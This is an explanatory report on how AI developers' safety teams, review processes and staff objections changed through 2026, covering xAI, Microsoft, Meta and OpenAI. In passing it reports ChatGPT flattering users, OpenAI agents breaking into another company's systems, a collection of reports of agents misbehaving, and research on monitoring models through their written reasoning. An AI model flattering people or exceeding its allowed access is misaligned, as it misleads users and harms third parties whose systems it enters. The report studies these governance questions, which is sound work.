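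If that is right, X skipped a review that the law required, but nobody has identified an xAI rule that required one. The launch also resembles an override, because X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, so it is unclear whether their warnings reached whoever approved the launch. Reporters have not established who that was.

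### xAI's safety staff up to December 2026

Three of xAI's senior leaders for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving in early December 2025, just as the image tools were arriving on X. After the scandal, the company tried to recruit more safety staff, advertising for engineers to build systems that detect abuse and threats to children, and for a manager to deal with law enforcement. The current size of the team is not public.

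Former employees disagree about where the pressure came from. Siddiqui and colleagues describe Musk as a constant presence at xAI from the spring of 2025, promoting a measure of how many seconds users spent with Grok. Devin Kim, an early engineer who rose to a leadership post, instead blames the co-founder Jimmy Ba. In a June 2026 lawsuit, Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored this and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim proposed, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment. If Kim is right, a chief executive who wants safety tests also needs a way to find out when a manager skips them.

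By then xAI had become a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. xAI promises in its published framework to name an owner for each major risk, but that person would not necessarily hear about an edited prompt or a tool opened to more users.

### Controls on prompts and settings

Software companies have long used controls that would make review harder to bypass. The simplest is a log of who changed which line, when and why. xAI could date the May 2025 edit to within minutes, so it probably had some such record. A log makes repairs faster and may deter people from skipping review, but it does not stop an unreviewed edit from going live.

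Two-person approval protects against unreviewed changes, provided the software refuses to publish a change until a second qualified person has agreed. This takes little time. If a company makes 20 prompt edits a week and the second person spends half an hour on each, review takes ten hours a week. Two-person approval protects less well against pressure from above, because a junior reviewer is unlikely to refuse an edit that the chief executive has asked for.

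A company can also test every edit automatically by having the model answer a fixed set of questions under the new prompt before the edit reaches users. The May edit would almost certainly have failed, since a few dozen questions about sport and cooking would have produced answers about South Africa. Rare faults are harder to catch. With 1,000 test questions, a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a fault that affects one in 10,000 has about a 10% chance. The questions also have to resemble real use. The July fault depended on hostile threads, so a test that asked Grok single polite questions could have missed it.

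Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for mistakes, and it helped journalists find the line about political incorrectness within days. Publishing them did not prevent the posts, because xAI published its instructions without waiting for feedback. Readers of a published prompt also cannot see old code that adds lines to it.

The main objection to such controls is that they slow urgent repairs. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce its flattery, and a review lasting until Wednesday would have left hundreds of millions of people with the more flattering version. A company can meet most of this objection by setting different rules for different kinds of change. One person on duty could switch a feature off or restore the last version that passed review. New wording would still need a colleague's approval and a short test, with a full review the next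 day.

Staff in a hurry may call every edit urgent, so someone outside the product team would have to count how often they use the fast route. Adding a feature is rarely urgent, and X's users would have lost very little if the image editor had launched a month later.

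## Cutting and dissolving safety teams

Two-person approval works only while the company employs a second person who knows what to look for. Since 2022, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have broken up or shrunk groups that did this kind of work, and headlines tend to use the same words for four different events.

In a layoff, employees leave and take their knowledge of the product with them. When a company dissolves a team, the group loses its manager and its shared task, but every member may still work at the company. A leader can also leave while the team continues, usually with less influence over budgets and launches. A company can also automate a task, with or without laying off the people who used to do it.

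These events often happen together. Microsoft moved most members of one team to other jobs and laid off the rest five months later. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team stopped being a separate team in the same week that its leader left. In the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026, the two sides disagreed about which of these events had taken place.

### Why a team's purpose matters

Suppose a company dissolves three ten-person teams on the same day. One approves new features before launch, another maintains the classifiers that block dangerous answers, and the third studies how to control AI systems that don't exist yet.

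When a company dissolves its safety teams, its chatbot at first refuses the same requests as before, because the refusals come from training that is already finished. But new features immediately start launching without review. The classifiers get worse over some months because nobody maintains them. Losing the research group may not affect a product for years, and the product would then lack a safety method that the group might have invented.

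A developer's decision to close a research team is weak evidence that its current chatbots have become less safe. It is still some evidence, because researchers on such teams have also improved current safeguards and may help colleagues with problems outside their official task. A finding of "no traceable change" means that nobody has connected a cut to a change in a product, but it doesn't show that the cut did no harm.

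### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The team helped product designers apply the company's principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote. It had created a role-playing game in which designers imagined how people might misuse their product. By 2022 the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into the company's whole range of software.

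In October 2022 Microsoft cut one of its responsible AI teams to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the organisation. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* cites a recording of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". Montgomery declined an employee's request to reconsider, but assured staff that the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into the groups that built the products. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team on 6 March 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

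Microsoft replied that it had added people to responsible AI work over six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, but gave no numbers. It kept that office, whose staff wrote its principles, and dispersed or dismissed the people who had shown designers what those principles meant for a particular product. Product teams can learn to do this themselves, and may do it better because they know the product, but the former employees doubted that they would.

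In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that an artist's name and a medium were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team suggested that Microsoft block the names of living artists and create a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made changes other than the ones the team suggested.

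If the employees are right, Microsoft never built two safeguards that its staff had proposed. The layoff cannot be the reason, because Microsoft eliminated the team after the memo was written. The team seems to have had no power to require the safeguards it recommended.

It is unclear whether the October cut contributed to the bizarre behaviour of the Bing chatbot the following February, when the team had about seven members. Nobody has reported that the team reviewed the chatbot, or that a larger team would have. Microsoft also launched it despite a warning from OpenAI, so an internal warning might not have changed much.

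### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta had dissolved a similar group earlier, in September 2022. Its Responsible Innovation team, set up in 2018, consisted of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta planned to reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job (Fortune, 2022).

Meta then broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It had laid off some of the team's members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of those who remained moved to the generative AI division, which Meta had formed in February to build products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) includes the company's confirmation. Computing's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* reported that Meta wanted to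 bring the staff closer to "core product development".

The usual argument for moving safety staff into product divisions was reasonable in 2023, when the new division was making the products most likely to cause trouble, but the usual objection also applied. Outsiders cannot tell whether the move helped or hurt safety more without knowing how much time the transferred staff still spent on safety work.

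No one has traced a change in a released Meta product to the team's break-up. There is no evidence that the old team would have seen or objected to the rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, which are the obvious candidate. Meta still had staff whose job was to catch such mistakes, and they approved the rules.

### Three teams at OpenAI

The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

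The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and news reports presented the dissolution as the result. But Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that the company also said the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the breakup started before they left, and their resignations cannot be the whole explanation.

The Decoder reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over the work. Schulman left for Anthropic the same year, as Leike did. Other safety researchers left one at a time, "sort of individually giving up", the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024). Such departures can empty a team as thoroughly as a layoff without the company having to announce them.

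OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, four days before the news that it had dissolved its Superalignment team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. The company had published new rules on self-harm on 8 May. Superalignment's task was research on systems that did not yet exist, so its end can hardly explain the hurried launch test, and nobody has shown that the team helped write the self-harm rules.

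OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned to work with fewer restrictions on publishing. The team advised on policies to help the company and society prepare for artificial general intelligence. Meyer describes how Brundage's job, which once included methods for safety testing, narrowed over six years until it excluded the near-term risks of AI. If OpenAI had dissolved the team a few years earlier, it could have lost people who worked on tests for its products, but in 2024 it mainly lost a source of advice.

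The team's economists joined Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and Brundage told colleagues that a new team called Mission Alignment would take over some projects. But Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, left OpenAI in 2024 after the team was dissolved, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. In May 2026 Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify about safety work at the company, Piedmont Exedra reported. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it is reassigning a team's staff and still lose some of them within months.

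OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. In February 2026 the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

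The seven people on the Mission Alignment team promoted OpenAI's mission and probably maintained no classifier and ran no launch tests, so moving them should not have changed ChatGPT's answers. But the work lost continuity, since any project that went from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment needed a new team twice in 16 months, and both people who had led that work had left by the summer of 2026. It is not publicly known who, if anyone, is now responsible for those projects.

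### Automated risk review at Meta

The teams at OpenAI had little role in deciding whether a given feature could launch, but for years Meta could not send an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users until its risk reviewers had approved it.

In the spring of 2025 Meta began to replace this process. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The new process has four steps:

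1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, software immediately returns a decision that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.
3. The product team makes the required changes.
4. The same team confirms that it has met the requirements, and launches.

People review a project if it involves new risks or if the product team asks them to. They no longer do so by default.

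Meta objected to this description. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that employees write the rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and the software applies them. Anything that the software flags, or that the rules do not cover, goes to a person. But Sherman confirmed that the process uses a questionnaire and gives an instant decision. He also listed AI governance and youth protection among the first areas it would cover, whereas Allyn and Bond had reported that Meta was only considering including them.

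The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as a decision. If employees have written a rule making teenagers' accounts private, software that applies the rule is not exercising judgement. But someone has to notice when a project raises a question that no rule covers, and that person will now often be someone on the product team. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

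The volume of Meta's reviews is a good argument for automating them. The company carries out tens of thousands a year, and Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that there is a limit to what people can do in that time. She also thought that automated systems needed human checks. Human reviewers can miss a few lines in a long document. Software applies each rule every time, but it finds only the dangers that somebody has already written down.

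The company says it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has reviewed. Auditing a small random sample can show how often the software fails, but it leaves most of the flaws unfound. Suppose the software handles 18,000 projects a year and misses a serious flaw in 1% of them, or 180 projects. If auditors check a random 900 projects, they will find about nine of those flaws, and about 171 flawed features will still reach users.

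According to the internal documents, Meta's Irish headquarters will keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, where the law is stricter, so users there may get more human review than users elsewhere. If Meta published the figures, comparing the problems found in Europe with those found in other regions would be a fair test of the new system.

### Job cuts in Meta's risk and integrity teams

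Meta eliminated jobs in its risk organisation on 23 October 2025 but did not disclose how many, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* put the number at 100 or more, including people who moved to other jobs. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that consistent, automated processes gave more reliable results than manual reviews, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas". Meta also merged its security and privacy team with two other groups that dealt with regulation.

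Automation may not have been the main cause of the cut. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* calls it plausible that Meta, which had hired heavily and almost doubled its revenue between 2020 and 2024, had put its procedures in order and needed fewer people to run them. If so, the cut need not have weakened anything. It is unknown how large the risk organisation was, so 100 people could be a tenth of the reviewers or half of them.

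By March 2026 Meta had extended the system to risks across the company. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI does a first pass in most cases while experts double-check for accuracy, and that Meta aims to make manual processes the fallback. This sounds stricter than the 2025 process, in which product teams confirmed their own compliance. Either Meta added a human check or Protti was describing the occasional audits more generously.

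Meta laid off a tenth of its roughly 78,000 employees that May, including members of the integrity teams that remove harmful posts, according to VCPost (2026). It was also cutting back on outside moderators (Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026)). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of the company's content review by June. According to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, Meta had explored cuts of up to 60% in some teams but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents achieved less than it had hoped.

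In November several Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation now depended on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (reported in Harrison Dupré 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

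An average can improve even if the problem that the employees describe is real. For example, human moderators might make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and ten in others. If AI reduced the 90 to 72 but raised the ten to 15, the total would fall by 13%, to 87, even though mistakes in the less common languages rose by half. Meta could show whether this is happening by publishing its results for each language.

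Staff cuts and a change in a product's performance are closer together here than in any other case, though Meta denies that performance fell. But these systems assess what users post and do not control what Meta's chatbots say, so the complaints are not evidence that the chatbots became less safe.

### When a company says the work continues elsewhere

All three companies said the work would continue under someone else. Such claims are often true, but outsiders can check them only in some cases.

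The work of AGI Readiness's economists is the easiest to trace, because Brundage named both their group and its new head. After Superalignment, OpenAI still had teams that did alignment research and published it, so work on the general subject clearly continued. That does not show how many people still worked on the narrower problem Superalignment was set up to solve, which was how to control systems smarter than humans. There is no public list of Mission Alignment's projects to trace.

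Microsoft's and Meta's claims about their ethics teams are harder to test. Both companies moved staff into product groups, where a person can keep the same title but spend most of the week on other work. A list of each old team's tasks and who now does each one would be enough for a first check, and it would reveal no trade secrets.

Meta's risk reviews are unusual because a regulator has a say in them. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion to settle a case with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the settlement requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. Auditors will therefore examine parts of the automated process, but because their audits cover privacy, they may never check whether the software missed a danger in a chatbot.

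The table classifies each case by whether and how a safeguard changed. None is a documented lapse in upkeep, perhaps because outsiders cannot see when a company misses a re-test.

| Case | What happened | Staff before and after | Change to a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | Transfers, then a layoff | About 30 in 2020, seven in October 2022, none from March 2023 | No traceable change; the dispute over image safeguards that Microsoft may never have built began before the layoff |
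| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Some layoffs, then dissolution | Unclear; most remaining members moved to the generative AI division | No traceable change |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders left; dissolution | About 25, then no separate team | No traceable change |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Leader left; dissolution | Unclear; members moved to several teams | No traceable change |
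| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Dissolution; leader took another post | Seven, all moved | No traceable change |
| Meta, risk reviews, from spring 2025 | Automation | Up to 90% of assessments to be automated | Enforcement: most launches no longer need a reviewer's approval, but no harmful feature has been traced to this |
| Meta, risk organisation, October 2025 | Layoffs and a merger of teams | About 100 or more jobs cut or moved, from an unknown total | No traceable change |
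| Meta, content moderation, 2026 | Layoffs and automation | Some teams reportedly smaller by half or two-thirds | Enforcement of rules on users' posts, which Meta disputes; no traceable change to its chatbots |

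## Staff who object and how companies treat them

In the earlier example, the chief executive released the model on Thursday with only the one-day filter. The biology evaluators still have their jobs, but they lost the argument and have no veto. They can try several ways of getting the safeguard changed.

The easiest way for staff to object is to report the problem internally. The report needs to reach someone who can change the safeguard and does not answer to the person it is about. Staff can also bypass the chief executive and appeal to the board, but this works only if the directors have the power to act and can check the complaint without relying on management.

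A petition needs enough signatures that ignoring it would harm the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Twelve evaluators would have that kind of leverage only if nobody else could do their work.

A resignation gets attention if the employee is well known or explains the reasons publicly, but it leaves the company with one fewer person looking for flaws. Staff who disclose problems publicly need evidence that outsiders can check, and they need legal protection because that evidence is usually confidential.

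### Reporting a concern inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy, published in October 2024, bans retaliation and offers staff an anonymous hotline. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the policy to report a suspected violation of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it. OpenAI promises to investigate and correct any violations it confirms.

Such a channel works better for broken rules than for bad judgement. An investigator could quickly establish that someone had released a dangerous model without a Safeguards Report. But the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, so the Thursday launch may not have broken any rule. The investigator could truthfully conclude that everyone had followed the procedure, and the filter would stay as it was.

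Anonymity is also weak in a small team. If only four people saw the virus results, their manager can guess who called the hotline.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that anyone who explained their resignation was probably giving up millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

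Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents containing similar terms, with his signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

Former safety staff often know which tests a company skipped, and the threat gave them a strong reason not to tell anyone. After the threat was removed, ordinary confidentiality agreements still barred them from revealing technical secrets.

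### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

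Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about as high as the one for severe harm in OpenAI's governance framework, so Ryan Beiermeister's reported objection to erotic chatbots would probably not have qualified. This part of the law also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, even when an employee accurately reports a deadly flaw.

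The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, the employer must prove that it had other grounds. However, the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and the directive may not help an engineer in San Francisco much.

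### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

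OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also maintained that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

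OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an inquiry that reportedly began after a September article about Astra. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Journal. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

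The researchers denied leaking the story. In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and other advisers, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. They also gave an account of each person's conduct:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job. He tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still working them out.
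- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He checked with his managers, discussed the work with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

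Korbak added on X that OpenAI had given him its reason only verbally and had not said which messages to METR were the problem. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

By the researchers' own account, Korbak communicated with METR, Balesni shared documents and Wang opened the email. OpenAI has not said publicly whether these were the violations it found. OpenAI described its policies as clear, but the researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Dated copies of those policies would help settle this, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If colleagues who had not campaigned for outside scrutiny used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the claim that the violations were a pretext would be much stronger. It is also possible that the three broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more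 harshly because of their views.

Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether the messages contained secrets.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Confidentiality and outside safety groups

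OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. A rival could save months of work by learning how Astra's design differs from earlier ones, and thieves could use details of the company's security. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, who pleaded not guilty. A safety researcher who decides alone what is harmless to share may be wrong.

Evaluators can learn little without confidential information. Suppose METR notices that a new model's written reasoning has become harder to follow, and asks its contact at OpenAI why. A test score would confirm the problem without revealing much. A description of the new design would help METR judge whether the problem will get worse, but it would also be the most useful answer for a competitor to have. METR's report will be weaker if the contact refuses to describe the design, but the contact may lose their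 job if they describe it and a manager later objects.

A company could reduce this risk by listing the subjects its contacts may discuss with evaluators, keeping the conversations on a recorded channel and naming someone to rule on unclear cases the same day. The records would protect the company against leaks and the employee against false accusations. These measures would not resolve every case, because evaluators will always need some information that is worth stealing.

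Korbak and colleagues warned that their dismissal had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. This is plausible but hard to measure, because an employee who decides not to call METR leaves no record of it.

### David Robinson's argument

David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch safety reports, explained his resignation in The Atlantic two days after the dismissals. Reporters found no connection between them. His argument has four steps:

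1. OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures.
2. These failures grow as models become more capable.
3. Developers therefore need the layered protection and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.
4. AI companies do not know how to work this way but other industries do, and much of the pressure to learn has to come from outside.

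The first step is hard to dispute if a company finds flaws only after release. But OpenAI does not rely on trial and error alone, since it also tests its models beforehand, and its tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Careful industries also learn from mistakes, as the nuclear industry did when it tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but they try to make most of their mistakes where they can do little damage.

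The evidence for the second step is suggestive. In 2025 ChatGPT flattered its users, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity, according to The News International. Some of the increase may come from closer review, since OpenAI says it is spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' records, as Bot Mutiny reported. More capable models can also help defend computer systems, but the worst possible failure is clearly more serious now that models can break into them.

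Redundancy works best when safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them, but if the same weakness defeats all three, one in ten does. AI developers often use one language model to monitor another, and the two may share weaknesses. Engineers also know far more about how a reactor fails than anyone knows about how a model a few months old does. Robinson accepts part of this objection. He called the industry's measures of whether models match human values "coarse" and wanted a new science of controlling models. The comparison with reactors works better for the systems around a model. For example, a second barrier between test agents and the internet would be ordinary engineering.

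Robinson, a safety staffer who quit OpenAI, wrote that he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. One employee cannot know everyone's background, but he had worked on 12 launches and would probably have met such people if they had much influence. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He said he had not pushed for change from inside because he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider it.

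OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The August pause and the cancelled release support the second claim. He also listed better security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. These are real improvements, but OpenAI made many of them after the Hugging Face incident, through the trial and error that Robinson criticised.

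### Resignations, a petition and what followed

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 drew attention partly because he had led OpenAI's Superalignment team. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time (Fortune, 2024). He also made a complaint about computing power that was specific enough for reporters to check, and other people familiar with the team later supported it.

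Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a two-page letter. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he wrote about "interconnected crises" and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he planned to study poetry. Sharma did not ask for a particular safeguard, so it is hard to say what Anthropic should have changed in response.

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang had coined the term "pacing". Signing together made it harder to single anyone out, and a slowdown across several companies would hurt each company less than stopping alone.

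In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

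| Objection | What changed afterwards | Evidence that the objection caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the threat to equity and released most former staff from their promise | Strong: it acted within days of the disclosure |
| Leike's statement, May 2024 | OpenAI's board formed its safety committee 11 days later, but the company did not restore Superalignment | Weak: only the timing |
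| Sharma's letter, February 2026 | No known safeguard; Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause that month | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI paused some training in August, and Altman later backed a slowdown | Moderate: the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results also explain the pause |
| The three researchers' letter, October 2026 | OpenAI agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors | Weak: Altman had promised outside access in September |
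| Robinson's essay, October 2026 | No traceable change | None |
| Staff doubts, November 2026 | Both companies said they might slow down, but no change was known by early December | Too early to tell |

The exit agreements were unusually easy to change because Piper had documents that OpenAI could not dispute, and withdrawing the terms delayed no products. The petitioners and Robinson asked for slower development, which could lose a company customers and revenue. Their best chance of getting it was probably just after a serious incident, when executives already had another reason to slow down.

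## Whether a company's structure changes its safeguards: the evidence

Jan Leike and David Robinson blamed OpenAI's priorities or culture for weaknesses in its safety work. Many outside critics make a narrower claim, that breaking up a safety team or moving it under a research manager makes a company's models less safe. Former employees can describe what happened after a reorganisation, but they cannot know what would have happened without it.

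### The argument in steps

The claim that losing a team weakened a safeguard depends on three premises:

1. The team did work on the safeguard that nobody else in the company did.
2. After the team was gone, nobody took over that work.
3. The safeguard in the released model got worse because the work had stopped.

A company might dissolve a two-person team that re-tests its self-harm classifier every month. If another team was already running the same tests, the company loses nothing. If its safeguards engineers take over the tests, the work continues in a different team. Even if nobody runs the tests any more, the classifier may still work well for a year.

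The first premise is often plausible for the dissolved teams at OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. The companies dispute the second, and nobody has established the third.

Showing that a new reporting line weakened safeguards requires a different argument, because the change doesn't have to stop any work. OpenAI's evaluators could run the same tests after July 2026 as before. A critic would have to find a warning that the old managers would have acted on and the new ones did not. Such a warning would normally be in an internal message that outsiders never see.

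### Other explanations for the same pattern

Leaders who want looser safeguards may also want a smaller safety team. If a chief executive cuts the team and relaxes the filters in the same month, the filters might have been relaxed even if everyone had stayed. At xAI, three senior safety leaders announced in December 2025 that they were leaving, just before Grok's image scandal. But by that summer the company had already dropped its precaution against teaching the model to make sexual images, so the departures could not have caused that decision, though the decision may have contributed to them.

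If safeguards that the lost team never worked on also loosened, the cause is more likely to be what the leaders wanted than the loss of the team.

Models also change while teams do, which can hide harm from a reorganisation or make it seem harmful when it wasn't. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions safely. Its successor would have reached 95% with the old safety team, but reaches only 92% without it. Anyone comparing the two models sees an improvement of two points, although losing the team lowered the successor's score by three. ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025 after a change in training, but a critic could have wrongly blamed any reorganisation that took place that spring.

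The public also hears mostly about failures. Suppose 20 companies reorganise their safety teams and four of them later have a serious incident, while 80 companies do not reorganise and 16 of them have one. The rate is 20% in both groups. Reporters will write about the four companies, and readers will see only cases in which a reorganisation was followed by an incident.

Collections of incidents are also a poor basis for comparing developers. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, which its compilers have not verified. They classed 121 of the reports as severe and 1,468 as negligible. The collection is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it doesn't record how often agents behaved well. A developer with ten times as many users could therefore have ten times as many reports without having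 a worse model.

### Grades for nine developers

One way around these problems is to compare several developers at once. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

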